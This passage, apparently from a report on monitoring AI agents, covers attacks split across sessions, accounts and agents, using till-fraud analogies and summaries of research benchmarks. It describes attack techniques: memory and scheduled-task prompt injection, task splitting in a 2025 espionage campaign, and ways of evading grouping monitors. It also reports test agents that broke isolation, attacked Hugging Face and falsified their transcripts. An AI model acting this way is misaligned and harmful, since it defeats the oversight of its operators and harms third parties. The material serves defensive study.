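| none | 12.00 |
| single test | 4.71 |
| mixture | 3.81 |

The mixture stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, so the agents carried out an average of 12.21 tasks instead of 24. At the original rate, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The early stops therefore explain much of the reduction, but probably not all of it. The attacker may also have held back to avoid an alarm. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without attacks, but with so few deployments, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

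The mixture did only slightly better than the single test in these short deployments. Singh calculated that over 100 tasks, an ideal attacker could cause about 14 excess violations against the mixture in each of two robot settings, compared with 35 and 24 against the single test.

### A cap on the total

A shop can also limit its losses without detecting who is stealing. Suppose the till blocks any refund that would take a clerk's total for the month above a cap. The clerk can't steal more than the cap through refunds that month, whether in one large refund or a hundred small ones. The cap is a safety property, and the till can enforce it as a monitor because it can block a refund before the total goes over.

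A refund cap burdens honest clerks and their customers. Suppose honest refunds average $1,000 a month, with a standard deviation of $200. A dishonest clerk can issue the honest refunds and steal the difference between their total and the cap.

| Monthly cap | Honest months in which the cap blocks a refund | Average theft possible per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 16% | $217 | $2,600 |
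| $1,400 | 2.3% | $402 | $4,820 |
| $1,600 | 0.1% | $600 | $7,200 |

A lower cap prevents more theft but blocks more legitimate refunds. Because the cap resets every month, the total a clerk could steal also keeps growing. A cap that never resets would limit that total, but it would eventually stop every honest clerk from issuing refunds. An honest clerk would reach a lifetime cap of $50,000 after about four years.

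A limit on totals is hardest on people who legitimately need large ones. If banks capped each customer's cash deposits at $10,000 a month instead of reporting large deposits, they would turn the café away on its fifth business day. A limit high enough for the café would let the drug dealer deposit all $49,500.

A cap and a cumulative sum work well together. The cap stops a clerk from taking $50,000 in one afternoon, a theft that a monthly test would detect only afterwards. If the clerk instead takes $400 every month to stay under the $1,400 cap, that is a shift of two standard deviations, and a cumulative sum tuned to a shift of that size would raise an alarm after about five months. Only much smaller thefts could continue for years.

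Caps work best when a monitor can measure the harm directly, as it can with money, and when a person can't get a new allowance by opening another account. Harm in a conversation has no comparable unit. A developer can cap the number of messages, but a cap of 20 may cut off a student who wants help with an essay without stopping an attacker who needs only five.

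## Attacks split across sessions and accounts

Before running a cumulative sum, someone has to decide which events belong in the same total. That was easy in the shop, where one cashier used one till. Now suppose a chain has a hundred tills, and a dishonest manager takes $1 a day from each of ten. Each till's daily count still has a standard deviation of $10, and the tills vary independently. The table keeps the threshold of 9.2 and assumes a test tuned to the right amount.

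| Tills added together | Daily theft in the total | Standard deviation of the total | Days until the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of the ten | $1 | $10 | 1,840 |
| the right ten | $10 | $32 | 184 |
| all hundred | $10 | $100 | 1,840 |

Adding up the right ten tills catches the manager ten times as fast as watching one of them. Adding up all hundred is no faster than watching one of those ten, because the other 90 tills add variation but no theft. In a chain of a thousand tills, catching the manager from the grand total would take 18,400 days. The chain can't try every group, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten tills out of a hundred.

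Companies that run AI systems face the same difficulty when an attacker spreads one attack over several sessions, accounts or agents.

### The time between planting and harm

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorts attacks by the time between planting something harmful, such as a false instruction, and the resulting harm.

| When the harm follows | What a monitor has to cover |
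|---|---|
| in the same step | each input and output as it occurs |
| later in the same session | the whole session |
| in a later session | what the agent writes to its memory and later reads back |
| at no fixed time | behaviour over hundreds of sessions, or the model itself |

The last row combines two problems. First, an agent's behaviour can drift gradually without anyone planting an instruction, and only a comparison over many sessions would reveal the change. Second, someone can train a hidden trigger into the model, which an audit of the agent's memory can't find because it isn't stored there.

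Some attacks plant content in memory during one session and cause harm in a later one. The planting looks like an ordinary write, and the harm begins with an ordinary read. A monitor that starts fresh each session can't connect the two, because no single session contains both.

Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks across sessions. Working alone, Chu classified the papers without a second reviewer, so the exact counts are uncertain. Two benchmarks published later that year partly filled the gap.

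### Attacks that continue in a later session

In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agents in isolated test environments with working files, email, calendars and simulated bank accounts. In 77 of their attacks, a malicious user spread the attack over several sessions. The user first planted something, such as a false entry in the agent's memory or a tampered add-on, and a later request that looked harmless triggered it. Experts wrote 31 of these attacks, and an automated attacker generated the other 46.

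Across twelve models, an average of 51% of the attacks spread over sessions ended in an unsafe outcome, ranging from 24.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 74.0% with GLM-4.7-Flash. The average was 35% when malicious users asked directly for something harmful, which suggests that spreading an attack over sessions helps the attacker. But the two sets of tasks differed, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse against the direct requests (28.3% unsafe). Claude Opus 4.6 also graded every run, including its own. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models.

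In those tests, the attacker came back to trigger the harm. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who plant one instruction and never return. The agent reads the instruction in an email or on a web page and copies it into either a memory file or a file of scheduled tasks. The software adds the memory file to the agent's instructions at the start of every session. It tells the agent to carry out the scheduled tasks every half hour, even if no user is present.

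Their benchmark, published in October 2026, includes 30 attacks through scheduled tasks and 36 through memory. After planting each attack, they started five fresh sessions and checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending private data to an outside address. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | Scheduled tasks (of 30): planted | Harm in first later session | Harm in fifth | Memory (of 36): planted | Harm in first later session | Harm in fifth |
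|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

The harm hardly faded between the first and fifth sessions, and the largest drop was two attacks out of 30. Xu and colleagues explain that the planted file stays the same, so every session starts from nearly identical conditions. The five sessions are therefore close to one trial repeated five times, and they don't show what would happen over months in which a user tidies the file.

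An attack succeeds only if the agent both stores the instruction and later obeys it, so the chance of success is

chance of planting × chance of harm once planted

For GLM-5 and the memory file, that is 9/36 × 4/9 = 4/36, or about 11%. A defender has two chances in principle to stop the attack, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on almost every instruction they had stored, so nearly all their protection came from not storing the instructions.

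Xu and colleagues tried three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B:

- They told the agent to treat stored files with caution. Planting fell to zero with Claude and almost to zero with GLM-5, but Claude's score on its ordinary tasks fell from 87.9% to 78.6%. With Qwen, successful attacks through memory rose from 52.8% to 72.2%.
- They told the agent that it could inspect the files and delete suspicious entries. No agent changed or deleted a single entry.
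- They had the software label both files as untrusted. The label reduced planting, but it stopped agents from acting on stored instructions in only one of six combinations of model and file, and that result was within the variation between repeated runs.

All three defences reach the model as text alongside the planted instruction, and by then a malicious entry looks much like a genuine reminder. However, the reminder came from the user, while the malicious entry came from a stranger's email. A monitor could record each entry's source when the agent writes it, then check that source when the agent later acts on the entry. Between sessions, the monitor would need to keep only a short label for each entry instead of the sessions themselves.

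### Separate notes and checks before consequential actions

An agent's own memory is a poor place to keep evidence against an attacker who can write to it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the monitor a separate memory. In its system, ShadowMem, a small language model updates notes about anything relevant to security before each action. The same model then reads the notes and the proposed action, and approves or blocks the action.

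The notes also reduce how much the monitor has to read. If it reread the whole history before every action, it would read about 5,000 turns in total over a 100-turn run. With short notes, the total grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

ShadowMem cut the success rate from 100.0% to 8.3% on attacks from STAC, the collection of ordinary-looking chains that Kekatos and colleagues used to test their approval rules. Agents still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. On attacks that repeatedly planted instructions in what the agent read, the success rate fell to zero, and agents completed 73.0% of harmless tasks, about as many as without the monitor. ShadowMem caught most attacks near their first malicious turn.

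These results come from single long runs. Wang and colleagues excluded attacks that poison the agent's memory and assumed the attacker had no access to the defence. The notes could in principle last from one session to the next, but the tests don't show how well they would work across sessions.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when to check actions. Its monitor skips steps that only read something and checks actions that would send information outside, change something that remains after the run, or deliver a result to the user. Writing to a memory file makes a lasting change, so the monitor would check it when the attack is planted.

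In one of their attacks, a shop's agent had two legitimate refunds to issue, and the shop had already refunded a third order. The response to the first of the new refunds came with a planted message claiming that the third order's refund had bounced. The agent checked the order number, amount and payee against genuine records and accepted the claim. Three steps after the message arrived, it refunded that order again, for $3,612.59, and otherwise completed its report as usual. A check of the payee and amount would have found nothing wrong.

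The monitor splits each proposed action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount, and uses a language model to trace where each part came from and what led the agent to choose it. It blocks the action if a source that outsiders can write to influenced the decision without justification or contradicts other evidence. An ordinary program checks that every passage the model cites appears in the record.

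Liu and colleagues collected 479 successful attacks on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and paired each with a harmless run of the same task. The runs contained 3,112 actions to check. ARGUS is an earlier monitor that also checks whether trusted sources support an action.

| Agent | Monitor | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | new method | 86.1% | 6.0% |
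| Claude Code | ARGUS | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| Codex | new method | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| Codex | ARGUS | 47.3% | 15.8% |

A false-block rate of 6% or 8% per action adds up over a run. The runs averaged just over three such actions each, so if errors were independent, about one harmless run in five would have at least one action blocked by mistake.

These attacks also took place within a single run, although one of the six entry points was a poisoned memory. The check depends on the record showing where a claim came from. If the planted message arrived in March and the refund came in May, the monitor would need either the March session or a source label that had stayed with the claim.

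### The 2025 espionage campaign

Each of these monitors follows one user's agent, so an attacker can defeat them by opening more accounts and giving each account a small part of the work.

Splitting up a task helps an attacker even within one account. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* found that breaking harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. Language models that read the parts together could judge the user's intent with up to 86% accuracy, but mixing in unrelated harmless steps made them much less accurate. If the attacker spreads the parts across several accounts, a monitor that reads one account at a time doesn't have all of them.

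Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic identified as sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into the computer networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a handful of cases.

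The attackers' software divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software tracked the whole attack and combined the results from different sessions, while each agent had only a fragment of the record. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people did the rest, mainly choosing targets and approving the major stages.

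The company attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second. After detecting the attack, investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. The report doesn't explain how they connected the accounts or what rule triggered the alarm, but it does show that splitting the work delayed detection without preventing it. A slower group might have gone undetected for longer, since this group's pace contributed to its detection.

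### Grouping requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, May 2026) describes that investigation as stitching together evidence from separate sessions, and presents a monitor that does this automatically as requests arrive.

They first built an attack to test it on. A coordinating model received a hacking exercise and passed parts of it to separate agents as ordinary engineering jobs. The coordinator, gpt-oss-120b, couldn't solve any of the hard exercises with a standard setup, but it solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them with help from agents based on GPT-5.2, a stronger model. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

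The new monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspiciousness from 0 to 1.
2. A program converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system compares that list with the centre of each existing group of requests, from all accounts. The request joins the nearest group or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
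4. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or if its group has collected enough suspicious requests from other sessions, a second language model reads it together with the group's most suspicious earlier requests. That model allows or refuses the new request.

In the third step, the system compares the request with a limited number of groups instead of with every earlier request, which keeps it fast. In the fourth, it adds up only the highest scores in the group, so an attacker can't lower the total by adding harmless requests. Attackers could lower the score that way with Corll's formula, because it used the share of suspicious messages.

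Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations taken from public records of coding and web-browsing agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | grouping | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
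| 100 | standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor also detected campaigns sooner. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones 100 to 1, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor. Part of that gain comes from missing fewer campaigns, because missed campaigns were counted as detected at their end. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic, because the second model reads only the few requests that the fourth step selects.

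Six people with full access to the monitor's design then spent two months attacking it, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found that varying file names and vocabulary could scatter one attack across several neighbouring groups, so the designers made the system check several related groups for each request. Some attackers tried to deceive the second model, for example with forged approvals, and the monitor caught them in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught people who were only trying to bypass the model's safety rules through prompts, because they reused variants of the same text under different user names.

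The harmless traffic was probably easier to distinguish from attacks than real traffic would be. Records of ordinary coding and browsing are likely to contain little legitimate security work, and a professional who tests a client's network makes requests much like an attacker's. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who disguises the parts thoroughly enough can still get some of the work done.

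### Why more harmless traffic weakens the monitor

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of grouping shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Their figures don't show this directly, because the comparisons at 10 and 100 harmless conversations use different false-alarm rates. Base rates explain part of the problem.

The example mixes 272 harmful conversations with 27,200 harmless ones. Refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means about 400 mistaken refusals. In the next table, the number of harmful conversations stays at 272 and only the amount of harmless traffic changes.

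| Harmless conversations | Refused at a rate of 1.47% | Rate needed to refuse only 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,720 | 40 | 1.47% |
| 27,200 | 400 | 0.147% |
| 2,720,000 | 40,000 | 0.00147% |

The number of attacks to catch is the same in every row. If the company can tolerate only 40 mistaken refusals, its monitor must be a thousand times less likely to refuse a harmless conversation in the last row than in the first. This requires higher thresholds, which cause the monitor to miss more attacks. The same is true of a standard monitor.

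Another problem with grouping is that groups fill up with harmless requests. Suppose the second model reviews a group once three of its requests have scored above 0.8, and 1% of harmless requests score that high by chance.

| Harmless requests in the group | Chance that at least three score above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Three high scores are strong evidence of an attack if the group contains ten harmless requests, but not if it contains a thousand. The company could require more high scores before a review, but an attack in five parts can produce at most five. It could also form smaller, more specific groups, but then the parts of one attack are more likely to end up in different groups, which is the weakness that the testers exploited. As with the tills, adding up evidence helps only if most of the events in the group are the attacker's.

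### Agents that acted as a group

Agents can also split an attack among themselves without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a practice program. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

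METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the messages together with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Agents wrote openly about finding the message board, and many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. A monitor reading just one such transcript could have raised an alarm about that agent.

It would have had much more trouble working out how the group was organised, because a single transcript contains an assignment from another agent, but not the chain that led to it or the number of agents working on the same project. One agent coordinated much of the early work and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

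The outcome of a single run could also be misleading. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others, for instance by trying to shut down their own practice target. Such a run looks like just a failure if judged only by its result, but the messages showed that it had supplied information to the group.

Some transcripts were also partly false. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7%. The cases it noticed were small trials, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Agents announced the technique on the message board and discussed what they could do with it, so the investigators had a second source to check the transcripts against.

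Monitors limited to single transcripts would presumably have missed these things, but METR didn't test any, and the company's safeguards were outside the scope of its review. The case suggests that events could also be linked by the messages that pass between agents. Brown and colleagues' monitor groups requests with similar content, but a coordinator and an agent that tampers with logs may write about different things. Here, one sent a message that the other received, which is the kind of link Lamport used to order events on different machines.

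To follow those links, the investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps, with some small errors. There was so much text that they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models in six days.

### Privacy and innocent users

Searching for an attack split across accounts intrudes on customers' privacy, which wasn't a concern with OpenAI's agents. A company has to compare what different people have written, perhaps over months, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. The comparison can also make an innocent person look guilty because of what strangers wrote. If 30 students on a computer security course do the same exercise from 30 accounts, their requests will be similar, moderately suspicious and close together in time, much like the parts of a distributed attack.

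At the 1.47% rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse something in 14,700 of them. The company might struggle to explain these refusals to users, because part of the evidence is in other people's conversations.

Deleting records soon protects users' privacy, but it lets patient attackers escape detection. Suppose a monitor needs three related requests to recognise an attack, and the company deletes everything after 30 days. An attacker who leaves more than 15 days between requests will never have three on record at once. At that pace, however, an attack of ten requests takes more than four months, during which the target may fix the weakness or change its passwords. Monitoring with short retention works best against fast attackers. The 2025 campaign made several requests per second and would have fitted easily into a period much shorter than 30 days.

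The company can also limit what it keeps within that time. In Brown and colleagues' design, it needs to keep only a centre and the most suspicious requests for each group. It could delete the text of other conversations after scoring them, but it could not reread them if an investigation later made them relevant.

Another reply is to review only groups that the monitor has flagged. The second reviewer in that design is a language model, so people don't normally have to read the conversations, and most requests never reach this reviewer. This limits who reads the text, but every request still goes through scoring and grouping. It also doesn't prevent mistakes about the students, because the monitor would flag a group like theirs.

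For students, the response to an automatic flag matters more than who reads the text. A student loses a few minutes if one request is refused, but could lose a whole course's work if the account is closed. The American tax investigators who seized money because of a pattern of deposits went straight to a severe response. A company could use the flag only to refuse or delay a request, and have a person examine the evidence before banning anyone.

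Attacks through an agent's memory raise less of a privacy problem. The instruction is planted in the same user's account where the harm occurs, so the monitor doesn't have to compare different people's records. The company already keeps the memory file between sessions, and labeling each entry with its source adds little to the data it holds.
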